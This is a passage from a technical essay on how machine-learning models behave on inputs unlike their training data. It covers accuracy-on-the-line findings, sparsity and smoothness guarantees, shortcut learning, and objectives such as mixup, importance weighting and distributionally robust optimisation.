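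However, these scores are for the best models, which Teney and colleagues chose using labelled images from the new hospitals. Accuracy on familiar hospitals did not identify these models. The experiment therefore shows that good models existed among the alternatives, but not how to find them from the training data. In practice, a small number of labelled images from the new hospitals may be enough to find them. When Teney and colleagues set aside 1% of the test images, fewer than 1,000, the models' accuracy on these almost perfectly matched their accuracy on the rest.

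### Does pretraining remove the problem?

Developers first train today's large models on a very broad collection of data, a stage called *pretraining*, and then adapt them to particular tasks. Pretraining may leave fewer inputs outside the support and determine more of the model's behaviour, and the experiments of 2020 partly support this. BiT was far more accurate than ResNet-50 on every stress test, and its copies disagreed with each other about half as often as ResNet-50's did, or less. But although BiT's copies shared all their pretraining, they still differed by more on corrupted images than on ordinary ones. On images with changed contrast, they differed by more than the copies of ResNet-50 did. For BERT, pretraining was itself a source of variation.

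*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) reports a single language model's accuracy on five tasks before and after moderate changes to the prompt. On a task of completing sentences with the right person's name, accuracy fell from 98% to 71% when the sentences followed new templates and to 83% when they were in another language. Adding typing errors to questions about prices lowered accuracy from 96% to 80%, and an irrelevant addition to multiple-choice exam questions lowered it from 65% to 55%. Other changes did little harm, and making the prompts longer in one task lowered accuracy by only one percentage point.

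So moderate shifts still cause errors in models with very broad pretraining, though these models mostly lose less performance than ResNet-50 does on corrupted images. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ and the language model's training text may have contained prompts of both the original and the altered kind, so the altered prompts may not lie outside the support of its training data. The results also do not test underspecification, which would require comparing several models with equal scores on the original prompts. D'Amour and colleagues repeated the adaptation stage with new seeds for BiT, which takes fairly little compute, but repeating the pretraining, as they did for BERT, takes vastly more for a large current model. A company that trains such a model only once has no second pretrained model to compare it with.

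## When is a model right about inputs unlike any it was trained on?

Models trained by ERM often do fairly well on shifted data, although the training objective gives no reason to expect it. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) used seven datasets, each drawn from several sources, to compare ERM with algorithms designed for distribution shift. Carefully implemented ERM achieved state-of-the-art results on all seven. Any explanation has to come from the learner's preferences among hypotheses consistent with the training data or from the shifts themselves.

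### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, ranging from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution against its accuracy on data from a shifted distribution. Both axes used the probit scale $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches differences close to 0% and 100%.

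For many shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. In the table, $R^2$ is the share of the variation that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a new collection made in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, likewise | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | its test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
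| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | the worst region in 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras | cameras in new places, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras | cameras in new places, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

Models usually lost accuracy after the shift, but held-out accuracy predicted how much. When Miller and colleagues varied the settings, the length of training or the number of CIFAR-10 examples, models moved along the line relating held-out accuracy to accuracy after the shift. The domain adaptation bound of Ben-David and colleagues limits how far apart the two accuracies can be, but it does not predict this pattern, because it would allow two models with equal held-out accuracy to differ greatly after the shift.

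A simple model shows how a line can arise. Suppose there are two equally common classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and the inputs in each class follow a normal distribution in $d$ dimensions with mean $y\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear rule that returns the sign of $\theta \cdot x$ then has accuracy $\Phi(\theta\cdot\mu / \sigma\lVert\theta\rVert)$. Now let the shift change $\mu$ to $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1, and $\sigma$ to $\gamma\sigma$. Substituting these values gives

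$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_Q) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_P) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

where $P$ is the training distribution and $Q$ the distribution in use. The last factor is the cosine of the angle between $\theta$ and a random direction, which is typically about $1/\sqrt d$. In high dimensions the second term almost disappears, and every linear rule lies on the same line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. If the slope is 0.7, a held-out accuracy of 95% becomes 87.5% after the shift, and 99% becomes 94.8%.

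High dimension helps here because the direction of the shift is independent of the model. If an adversary who knew $\theta$ pointed $\Delta$ the opposite way, the cosine would be −1 for that model and something else for others, and the linear relationship would disappear. The derivation also covers only inputs within the support, because a normal distribution has positive density everywhere. The real experiments go beyond the support, since a distribution of clear photographs could hardly produce foggy ones, and the fit for fog was still 0.990.

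### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues also found shifts with no clear linear relationship between held-out accuracy and accuracy on the new inputs. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, models with 95% held-out accuracy scored from about 50%, the accuracy expected from random guessing, to 95% at a new hospital. When independent Gaussian noise was added to the pixels of CIFAR-10 images, $R^2$ was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of correlations between pixels as the images. This agrees with the normal model, which predicts a line when the shift preserves that pattern up to scale.

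Models with higher held-out accuracy can even do worse after a shift, as Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found on several datasets in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. In that case, a developer who keeps the model with the best held-out score will discard the ones that work best in the new setting. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that mislabelled training data combined with features irrelevant to the task can be enough to cause this. To fit a wrong label, a model may have to give weight to those features, and a shift in them then affects its answers.

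More recent work suggests that averages hide many such cases. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained up to 4,200 models per dataset, then searched the shifted test data for the subset on which accuracy correlated most negatively with held-out accuracy. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation was 0.86 over all 71,433 images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. Models that were more accurate on familiar hospitals therefore tended to be less accurate on more than three quarters of the new images.

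An overall average can hide poor accuracy on unusual inputs. Suppose model A is right on 80% of ordinary new images and 60% of unusual ones, while model B is right on 90% and 50%. If 30% of the images are unusual, A scores 74% overall and B scores 78%. B looks more robust, but it is less accurate on unusual images, so a clinic that mostly sees unusual cases would do better with A.

A search over so many images could produce a negative correlation by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues measured the correlations on models that were not used in the search. The correlation was also negative, though different in strength, when the search and the measurement used different families of architecture. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. The images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the subsets found by the search are not simply collections of hard or mislabelled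 images. Choosing the images farthest from the training data in the feature space of CLIP, a model trained on images and text, did not reveal the failures either.

The size of the effect varies, however. For sketches of objects, the largest subset with a correlation below −0.3 had 250 of 3,929 images. The search also needs the correct labels of the new images, so it can reveal a failure but not predict one. In the published version, Salaudeen and colleagues write that the positive correlation "can be" an artifact of averaging, whereas in the earlier version they wrote that it often is. The average is still informative for someone whose images will have the same mixture as the benchmark.

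For the same reason, how well ERM appears to handle unseen inputs depends on the benchmark. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* shows that the strong positive relationship between models' accuracy before and after a shift disappears when the shift reverses a misleading correlation in the training data. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* finds that most leading benchmarks still show this relationship, and interprets this as evidence that their shifts do not penalise reliance on misleading features. If so, ERM's good results on these benchmarks show only that it copes with the shifts they contain.

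*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) tests the harmful kind of shift by combining data from several sources and changing how strongly the source is associated with the label. Across five random seeds, a model's accuracy on its worst group in familiar data did not strongly predict its accuracy on the worst group after the shift. Five seeds is a small sample, but the result agrees with the wide spread of results at Camelyon17's new hospital.

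### What the objective leaves to inductive bias

A model is right outside the support when its inductive bias has selected a suitable hypothesis from those that fit the data. In neural networks, this bias has several sources. The *architecture* determines which functions the network can represent and which it represents easily. The *optimiser*, which adjusts the weights, determines which of the many good settings training reaches. The *initialisation* sets the starting weights, and *pretraining* replaces a random start with weights learned from other data.

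A model's starting weights, optimiser, pretraining data and architecture can each affect whether it is right about unseen inputs. Take the linear model $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and suppose that the target is $3x_1$ and $x_2$ is zero in all training data. Gradient descent changes $w_2$ by an amount proportional to $x_2$, so $w_2$ keeps its starting value. If that value is zero, the model ignores $x_2$ and is right everywhere. If it is 5, the model has the same training error but is wrong wherever $x_2$ is not zero. Weight decay, a common addition to the optimiser that steadily shrinks all weights, would bring $w_2$ to zero from any starting value. Pretraining on data where $x_2$ varies without affecting the answer would also leave $w_2$ near zero, and an architecture that accepts only $x_1$ would have no $w_2$.

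The same bias can fail when an irrelevant feature is coded differently, even if the task, objective and optimiser stay the same. Suppose the target is $x_1 + 1$ and the model also has a constant term $c$. If $x_2$ is 0 throughout training and all weights start at zero, training sets $c$ to 1 and leaves $w_2$ at 0, so the model's predictions remain correct when $x_2$ changes. If the coding is reversed, so that $x_2$ is 1 throughout training, $w_2$ and $c$ receive identical updates and both end at ½. When $x_2$ changes to 0 in use, the prediction is ½ too low.

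Miller and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet were more accurate both before and after the shift. On satellite images, the line relating the two accuracies was the same for pretrained networks as for networks trained from scratch, but on wildlife photographs it was different. They conjecture that ImageNet's varied camera angles teach networks to ignore viewpoint, which helps with new wildlife cameras but not with satellites that always look straight down. If so, pretraining helps when its data vary in a way that the task's own data do not. Weight decay also affected the relation between the two accuracies for the pretrained wildlife models.

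### Rules that use few features

Aaronson and colleagues turn one such bias, a preference for rules that depend on few features, into a guarantee. Let each input have $n$ features. A rule is *$k$-sparse* if it depends on at most $k$ of them. Let $d$ be the VC dimension of the rules available once those $k$ features are fixed, and suppose that the true rule $f$ is itself $k$-sparse and belongs to the class. Then there is a constant $C$ such that, with

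$$m \ge C\,\frac{d + k\log n}{\varepsilon}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon}$$

independent training examples, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. Every $k$-sparse rule $h$ that fits all the training examples has an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$ under every distribution $Q$ that meets one condition. Write $A$ for the set of features that $f$ or $h$ depends on. The features in $A$ must have the same joint distribution under $Q$ as under the training distribution $P$.

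Features outside $A$ may change arbitrarily, so $Q$ may lie entirely outside the support of $P$, where the classic bound alone gives no guarantee. But whether $h$ and $f$ disagree on an input depends only on the features in $A$, which have the same distribution under $P$ and $Q$. The error rate of $h$ is therefore the same under both, and the classic bound on it under $P$ also holds under $Q$.

The term $k\log n$ appears because the learner doesn't know which features matter. There are at most $n^k$ ways to choose $k$ features, and the VC dimension of all $k$-sparse rules together is at most $4d + 10k\ln n$. With five relevant features, $10k\ln n$ is about 345 when there are 1,000 features and 691 when there are a million. Adding irrelevant features therefore raises the bound only logarithmically, in contrast to the exponential growth for targets that can vary separately in every small cube.

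The condition must cover the features of $h$ as well as those of $f$. In the corner-pixel example, the true rule is $f = x_1$, the learned rule is $h = x_1 \oplus x_2$, and $x_2$ is always 0 in training and 1 in use. $h$ fails on every input in use, even though the distribution of $x_1$, the only feature $f$ uses, has not changed. This does not violate the theorem, because $A$ contains both features and the distribution of $x_2$ has changed. If the learner considers only 1-sparse rules, it excludes $h$, and the guarantee for $x_1$ holds however the distribution of $x_2$ changes. With $k = 2$, both rules remain, and each has a guarantee for a different family of distributions.

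The features in $A$ need not match exactly. The weight ratio from the example of the two hospitals, applied to these features alone, measures how far they overlap:

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \inf_{E\,:\,Q_A(E)\,\ge\,\varepsilon}\ \frac{P_A(E)}{Q_A(E)}$$

Here $P_A$ and $Q_A$ are the distributions of the features in $A$, and $E$ runs over all events with probability at least $\varepsilon$ in use. If the ratio is at least $r$, the guarantee still holds if $r\varepsilon$ replaces $\varepsilon$ in the formula for $m$, so the learner needs about $1/r$ times as many examples. When only the corner pixel changes, the weight ratio is 0 for whole images but 1 for a set $A$ that leaves out the pixel.

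If no sparse rule is perfect, the guarantee weakens considerably. The rule with the lowest training error has an error rate in use of at most $(\text{opt} + \lambda)/r + \varepsilon$, where opt is the lowest risk that any rule in the class achieves under $P$, and $\lambda$ is the joint error from the domain adaptation bound. With opt at 1%, $\lambda$ at 3% and exact overlap ($r = 1$), the bound is 4% plus $\varepsilon$. With $r = 0.1$, it is 40% plus $\varepsilon$, and more training data can reduce only $\varepsilon$.

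### From features to directions

Sparsity depends on how the input is divided into features. A rule that uses only a photograph's average brightness depends on every pixel, so it isn't sparse in pixels, even though it needs only one number. Aaronson and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to *subspace juntas*, rules of the form $f(x) = g(Wx)$, where the matrix $W$ reduces the $n$ features to $k$ weighted sums. The inputs' projections onto the subspace spanned by the rows of the true rule's $W$ and the learned rule's $W$ must have the same distribution in both settings, or overlap with weight ratio at least $r$. The inputs may change freely in every direction perpendicular to this subspace.

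Rules that combine all the features need more training data than rules that use only one. For an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 pixel values, rules that compare one pixel with a threshold have a VC dimension of at most 127 by the formula above. The VC dimension rises to 150,528 for rules that compare a weighted sum of all the pixels with zero. The number of training examples needed for these weighted-sum rules grows in proportion to the number of features, rather than to its logarithm.

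The function $g$ must also be reasonably simple. Suppose $g$ returns 1 when the whole-number part of its input is odd and 0 when it is even. Even though $g$ is fixed, the rules $g(w\cdot x)$, for all vectors $w$ of length 1, can label arbitrarily large sets of points in every possible way. Their VC dimension is therefore infinite, and the guarantee no longer holds. Aaronson and colleagues prove a finite bound on the VC dimension when a fixed number of polynomial inequalities defines $g$, which covers ReLU networks used as classifiers.

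### From California to Texas

Aaronson and colleagues tested the idea on United States census data from 2024. They trained logistic regression, a linear classifier, to predict whether a Californian earned more than $50,000 a year, and applied it to people in Texas. Of the 711 columns in the data, 287 came from features that researchers normally use for this task. A penalty on the size of the weights set many of them to zero, and weakening the penalty let the model use more columns. The table gives balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies for the two classes, averaged over five random splits of the Californian data.

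| Columns in use | California, held out | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 42 | 86.3% | 85.4% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Held-out accuracy in California hardly changed beyond 102 columns, so one could not have predicted from it that accuracy in Texas would fall by more than nine points. The columns that entered the model late also tended to differ more in distribution between the two states, as one would expect from the theorem.

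The number of columns is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In Texas, going from 102 to 604 columns coincided with a loss of only 1.4 points, while adding the last 98 coincided with a loss of 8.1. The penalty keeps weights small, but at its weakest setting it may have allowed large weights on categories that are rare in California, such as birth in Texas, which is common among Texans. Aaronson and colleagues claim only an association. They compared the columns one at a time, whereas their theorem concerns the joint distribution, and they do not know which features the true rule depends on.

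### Smooth targets beyond the training range

The sparsity theorem doesn't help when a relevant feature itself leaves its training range. If an engine model is trained on temperatures up to 80 degrees and must predict behaviour at 100, the weight ratio is zero. A guarantee then needs an assumption about how the target continues outside that range.

*Into the Danger Zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) assumes that the target is *holomorphic*, meaning that it extends to complex inputs and has a derivative there. Polynomials, exponentials and sine waves are examples. This is a very strong kind of smoothness, because if two holomorphic functions of one variable agree on an interval, however short, they agree wherever both extend. The function $3\max(0,x)$, which fitted every example of the target $3x$ between 1 and 2, has a corner at zero and so is not holomorphic.

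Knowing the function on an interval would settle its values elsewhere, but a learner has only finitely many examples, and small errors can grow quickly outside their range. One polynomial of degree 10, the Chebyshev polynomial $T_{10}$, stays between −1 and 1 on the interval from −1 to 1, but equals 262,087 at $x=2$. An error of 0.00001 times this polynomial is practically invisible in the training range and is 2.6 at 2. For high degrees, each further degree multiplies the value at $\omega$ by about

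$$\zeta(\omega) = \omega + \sqrt{\omega^2-1}$$

which is 1.56 at $\omega=1.1$ and 3.73 at $\omega=2$.

Adcock and colleagues identify conditions that keep this growth under control. Their training inputs are uniform between −1 and 1 in every coordinate, and there may be infinitely many coordinates. The inputs in use can lie anywhere in a larger box. Non-negative numbers $b_i$ describe how strongly the target may vary with each coordinate $i$, with smaller values for smoother dependence, and a number $\varepsilon$ sets an overall budget. If the box runs from $-\omega$ to $\omega$ in every coordinate, the main requirement is

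$$\big(\zeta(\omega)^{2/p-1} - 1\big)\sum_i b_i < \varepsilon$$

for some $p$ between 0 and 1. The $b_i$ must also decay quickly enough for the sum of their $p$-th powers to be finite, even after each $b_i$ is replaced by the largest value from that coordinate onwards. With $m$ noiseless examples, the largest error anywhere in the box is then, with high probability, at most a constant times

$$\left(\frac{m}{\log^4 m}\right)^{1-1/p}$$

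For $p = 1/2$, the error bound shrinks almost as fast as $1/m$. Extending the range by 10% then requires the $b_i$ to add up to less than $0.36\,\varepsilon$. Doubling the range requires them to add up to less than $0.02\,\varepsilon$, so the target must be about 18 times smoother by this measure.

High dimension is less of an obstacle here than for targets that are merely smooth. The $b_i$ have to shrink, so later coordinates matter less, and if the $b_i$ shrink fast enough, the box can even grow wider without limit from one coordinate to the next. Adcock and colleagues call this a blessing of high dimensionality. With infinitely many coordinates, the error within the training range already falls as a power of $m$, and extrapolation to a suitable box keeps the same power. The error within the range falls exponentially fast when there are few coordinates, but stable extrapolation loses that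 speed.

The learner needs only a box that contains the support of the distribution in use, and all of that distribution's probability may lie outside the training range. By contrast, standard bounds for regression add a penalty for the distance between the training distribution and the distribution in use, and more data cannot reduce this penalty. Lengthening the sides of a $d$-dimensional cube from 1 to $1+\delta$ gives a distance that grows like $\delta\sqrt d$, so these bounds soon become useless in high dimensions.

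In experiments with a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing and with equations for fluid flow, the error outside the training range fell steadily as the sample grew, but more slowly than the error inside it. However, the theorem for neural networks covers a family of networks with smooth tanh units that imitate polynomials, not the ReLU networks whose outputs become straight lines. Noise also weakens the guarantee. If every label is off by the same small amount $\eta$, the bound gains a term proportional to $\eta\sqrt m/\log^2 m$, which grows for large samples. A classifier's labels jump from one class to another, so they are not holomorphic. The result therefore suits the numerical simulations Adcock and colleagues designed it for better than it suits photographs.

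### When the simple rule is the wrong one

A preference for simple rules helps only if the true rule is simpler than the others that fit. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of photographs in which cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand. Let $x_1$ record whether the animal is a camel and $x_3$ whether the ground is sand. If the two always match in training, the rules $x_1$ and $x_3$ both fit perfectly and both use one feature, so sparsity favours neither. A rule like $x_3$, which works in training because of a correlation that may not hold on new inputs, is called a *shortcut*.

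Suppose that camels and cows are equally common, and that in use each animal is equally likely to stand on sand or grass. Each feature on its own then has the same distribution as in training, but the shortcut is wrong half the time. The sparsity theorem correctly gives no guarantee here, because the joint distribution has changed and the weight ratio is zero. If 1% of training photographs had shown an animal on the other's usual ground, the ratio would have been 0.01 divided by 0.5, or 1/50. A sample about 50 times as large as usual would then be enough for the guarantee, since it would contain photographs that the shortcut gets wrong.

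Real networks often rely on the simpler feature. In the collage experiment of Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, networks trained in the ordinary way relied on the handwritten digit. That preference was the wrong bias in three of the four tests. *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a similar pattern. It assigns each feature a strength, and when two features were correlated, classifiers usually followed the stronger one. The strength depends on the classification method as well as the data.

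A network may follow a shortcut even when it has learned the right feature. *The Objective Decides* (2026) examines networks that predict how physical systems evolve, where the reliable feature is an invariant, a quantity that stays constant over time. In one experiment with twelve models and a misleading shortcut, the invariant could be read perfectly from the internal values of all twelve. Six of them still relied on the shortcut and had an accuracy of 0.14 outside the training distribution, while the six that used the invariant scored 1.00. Finding the right feature inside a network is poor evidence that its answers depend on that feature. A separate measure of whether each model used the invariant had a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy outside the training distribution, but a high correlation is easy to obtain with only twelve models in two distinct groups.

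### Why training data cannot confirm the assumption

Training data are not always enough to check the assumption behind a guarantee. In the red-corner photographs, the training data are the same whether the true rule is $x_1$ or $x_1 \oplus x_2$, so every test on those data, including any held-out score, gives the same result in both cases. If the learner returns $x_1$ and the true rule is $x_1 \oplus x_2$, the sparsity theorem is still true, but its condition fails because the true rule depends on a feature whose distribution has changed.

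Assuming the target is smooth has the same problem. If measurements are accurate only to 0.0001, no sample from the range −1 to 1 can distinguish a target from that target plus 0.0001 times the Chebyshev polynomial $T_{10}$, yet the two differ by 26 at $x = 2$. Both functions are holomorphic, but they differ in how small the numbers $b_i$ can be, and those numbers determine how far the guarantee extends.

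Unlabelled inputs from the new setting let a user check whether the features that the learned rule depends on have kept their distribution, but not whether the true rule depends on other features. Agreement between models can also help predict accuracy without new labels. In *ODP-Bench* (2025), predictions of accuracy based on agreement had a rank correlation with actual performance of 0.979 on shifted microscope images of cells and 0.926 on artistic versions of ImageNet objects. But models that have all learned the same shortcut will agree even when the shortcut leads to wrong answers.

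Theory can sometimes justify the assumption. Adcock and colleagues cite proofs that the solutions of many families of differential equations depend holomorphically on the equations' parameters, so an engineer who trusts the equation has grounds for the assumption before collecting any data. For photographs or medical records there is usually no such equation, so the evidence has to come from labelled cases in which the suspect correlation is different. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, accuracy on the worst group changed almost linearly with a parameter for the strength of the shift. A stress test at a few strengths could therefore estimate accuracy at others, but only if someone already suspects that the source of the data matters.

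## Can a different training objective constrain the unseen regions?

Researchers have tried to build assumptions about unseen inputs into training by minimising something other than the empirical risk. ERM scores a model only at the training inputs. Other objectives can score it at additional inputs, change how much each example counts, or use information that ERM discards, such as which hospital supplied each scan.

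### A cloud around each example

The empirical risk is an average over a distribution that puts all its probability on the $n$ training examples. *Vicinal risk minimisation* spreads each example's share over a small neighbourhood, called its vicinity. Vapnik proposed the principle in the 1990s, and Chapelle and co-authors developed it in 2000. With $\nu_i$ for the distribution around example $i$, the objective is

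$$R_v(f) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \nu_i}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

A common choice for $\nu_i$ is a normal distribution centred on $x_i$, with the label unchanged. The effect is easy to calculate for the linear model $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ with squared loss, when the target is $3x_1$ and $x_2$ is zero in all training data. If the noise has standard deviation $s$ in each coordinate, the objective becomes

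$$R_v(w) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (w\cdot x_i - y_i)^2 + s^2\,(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$$

This objective sets $w_2$ to zero, whereas ERM leaves it unconstrained. It also introduces a slight error in $w_1$, which becomes 2.97 instead of 3 if $s = 0.1$ and $x_1^2$ averages 1.

The noise produces inputs outside the support, since almost every point in the clouds has a non-zero $x_2$. But the model's predictions there come from the assumption that labels don't change within a cloud. If the true target were $3x_1 + 2x_2$, the training data would be the same, the objective would again set $w_2$ to zero, and the model would be wrong wherever $x_2$ is not zero.

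The answer is also zero far from the clouds, because a linear model has to continue in a straight line. If a model class can vary separately in every small region, its behaviour inside the clouds doesn't constrain its behaviour outside them, and clouds cover very little of a high-dimensional space. In a 100-dimensional unit cube, boxes with edge 0.2 around a million examples fill less than $10^{-63}$ of the volume.

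Zhang, Hsieh and Tao (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Vicinal Risk Minimization Principle*, describe two interpretations of the method, both from Chapelle and co-authors. The clouds can be seen as a better estimate of the training distribution than isolated points, or as a way of smoothing the loss. The bounds that Zhang and colleagues prove, which assume that the functions in the class change gradually, suggest that the method can work if the class is simple or the vicinities suit the data. These bounds apply to the risk under the training distribution, so they offer no guarantee outside its support.

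### Mixup

Mixup places the extra probability between examples. It draws two training examples and a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and trains on the weighted average of both the inputs and the labels:

$$\tilde x = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

Suppose one scan has features (0.2, 0.6) and label 0, another has features (0.8, 0.4) and label 1, and $\lambda = 0.7$. The mixed input is (0.38, 0.54) and its label is 0.3. With cross-entropy, the loss at that point is lowest when the model predicts a 30% probability of an abnormality.

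Mixup assumes that label probabilities change linearly between any two examples. For the threshold rules with training inputs at 0.4 and 0.6, this assumption gives a sensible 50% at the midpoint, where the consistent rules disagree. It gives a wrong answer if the true label is 1 at both ends of the interval [0, 1] and 0 in the middle, because mixing 0.1 and 0.9 equally assigns label 1 to 0.5.

Mixup changes what a network learns on the line segments between training examples. In *Beyond Dark Knowledge*, Medina, Honeine and colleagues (2026) took teacher networks trained without mixup and used their outputs on mixed images to train smaller networks. The smaller networks behaved more linearly between examples than their teachers did. They were also more accurate than a baseline, and their overconfidence was lower by a factor of about ten.

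However, the segments all lie inside the convex hull of the training set, and nearly all test images lie outside it. Mixup never evaluates the model on such images, so it can affect predictions on them only through the network's inductive bias. It also adds no constraint in directions in which the data do not vary. If $x_2$ is zero in every example, it is zero in every mixture, so $w_2$ stays free. Similarly, mixing photos that all have red corners never produces a photo with a yellow corner.

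### Importance weighting

If the distribution in use, $Q$, is known, one can try to minimise the risk under $Q$ by giving each training example a weight. Let $p$ and $q$ be the densities of the inputs under $P$ and $Q$. If each input has the same label probabilities in both settings, then

$$R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell(f(x),y)\right]$$

provided that $p(x)$ is positive wherever $q(x)$ is. Where $p(x)$ is zero the ratio is undefined, and no training example exists there to carry the weight. Importance weighting can thus correct for inputs that are rare in training but not for inputs outside the support.

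Even inside the support, the weights can be too uneven to be useful. In the two-hospital example, scans from the unusual scanner are 300 times as common at the second hospital as at the first, so they get a weight of 300, while all others get about 0.7. Statisticians measure how much information is left after weighting by dividing the sample size by the average squared weight. That average is about 90 here, so a thousand training scans give about as much information as 11 scans from the second hospital.

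The objective also does not rank hypotheses that fit the sample perfectly, whatever the weights, because a hypothesis with zero loss on every example has zero weighted loss. Different weights may still lead gradient descent to a different one of these hypotheses.

### The worst distribution nearby

Often nobody knows $Q$. *Distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO) instead minimises the largest risk over a set $\mathcal U$ of distributions that might occur:

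$$\min_{f}\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal U} R_Q(f)$$

The set $\mathcal U$ is typically a ball of distributions around the training sample, as Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Stochastic Optimization*. Which unseen inputs the objective covers depends on the distance measure used to define the ball.

Suppose the measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If $Q$ gives weight $q_i$ to training example $i$, its divergence from the sample is $\sum_i q_i \log(nq_i)$. If $Q$ puts any probability on an input outside the sample, the divergence is infinite. Every distribution in the ball is therefore a reweighting of the training examples, so the objective does not depend on the model's answers to any other input, whether inside or outside the support of the data distribution.

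The *Wasserstein distance* is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. A Wasserstein ball of radius $\rho$ includes distributions in which every training input has moved by up to $\rho$. It also includes some in which 1% of the probability has moved by $100\rho$ and the rest has stayed put. For a linear model with absolute loss, if inputs can move anywhere and keep their labels, the worst case has a simple form:

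$$\sup_{W(Q,\hat P)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_Q\,|w\cdot x - y| \;=\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n |w\cdot x_i - y_i| + \rho\,\lVert w\rVert$$

Here $\hat P$ is the distribution that gives each training example probability $1/n$. In the example where $x_2$ never varies, the extra term sets $w_2$ to zero, as Gaussian clouds do.

It is hard to choose a ball that contains realistic changes but no changes of label. For an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 pixel values between 0 and 1, brightening every pixel by 0.1 moves the image a distance of about 39. Replacing a patch of 20 × 20 pixels moves it by less than 35, even if every value in the patch changes by the maximum of 1. A ball large enough to include slightly brighter versions of a medical scan would therefore also include versions with a small tumour painted over, and the model would be trained to label those "tumour" too.

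Li and colleagues study decisions for which there are no data from the target distribution, such as how much of a new coffee to stock. They treat the target and the available sources, such as sales of similar coffees, as independent draws from one distribution over distributions. They use the sources to estimate which distributions are plausible, then minimise the worst expected loss among them. But they assume that the target has the same support as the sources, so the method covers new distributions only over familiar outcomes.

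### Group DRO and perfect fits

Sometimes the training data come in known groups, such as hospitals. *Group DRO*, which Sagawa and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2019, takes all mixtures of the groups as the set $\mathcal U$. The risk under a mixture is a weighted average of the groups' risks, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The objective is therefore

$$\min_f\ \max_{g}\ R_g(f)$$

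where $R_g$ is the risk in group $g$. Suppose 99% of scans come from one hospital and 1% from another. Model A has an average loss of 0.02 at the first and 0.60 at the second, and model B has 0.05 and 0.10. ERM prefers A, whose overall average is 0.026 against 0.051 for B. Group DRO prefers B, because its worst group does better.

A large network may not have to trade off one group's loss against another's. If it fits every training example perfectly, each group's training loss is zero, and so is the largest. Every other perfect fit has the same score, so group DRO, like ERM, leaves open which of them training will find. Cross-entropy loss never quite reaches zero, but a network can bring it close to zero in all groups at once. Sagawa and colleagues therefore stressed regularisation. A strong penalty on the weights, or stopping training early, prevents a perfect fit, and reducing the loss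 in one group may then increase it in another.

There are exceptions. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) mentions that group DRO improved accuracy on rare groups of bird photographs even for a model with 100% training accuracy. The gain probably came from the path training took, since reweighting the groups changes each step of gradient descent. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues prove in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) that, under technical conditions, the solution of a worst-group problem like group DRO's is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the groups' risks. Group DRO is then close to ERM with weights that the algorithm chooses.

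*Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (Freni, Fries and colleagues, 2026) applies the same objective to random forests. A regression tree divides the whole input space into regions, called leaves, and predicts one number in each. A forest averages the predictions of many trees. The paper's main method grows the trees in the usual way, then recalculates the leaf values to minimise the largest error over the training environments. In a simulation with three environments, this lowered the largest mean squared error from 24.9 to 16.8 (the lowest possible value was 16.6) and raised the average error from 12.8 to 13.7.

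Freni and colleagues point out that the objective does not determine every leaf value. If a leaf contains no examples from the worst environment, its value can vary without changing the objective, as long as no other environment becomes the worst. Their algorithm starts from the ordinary forest's values and tends to stay near them, so the predictions in such leaves still depend largely on ERM.

### Invariance across environments

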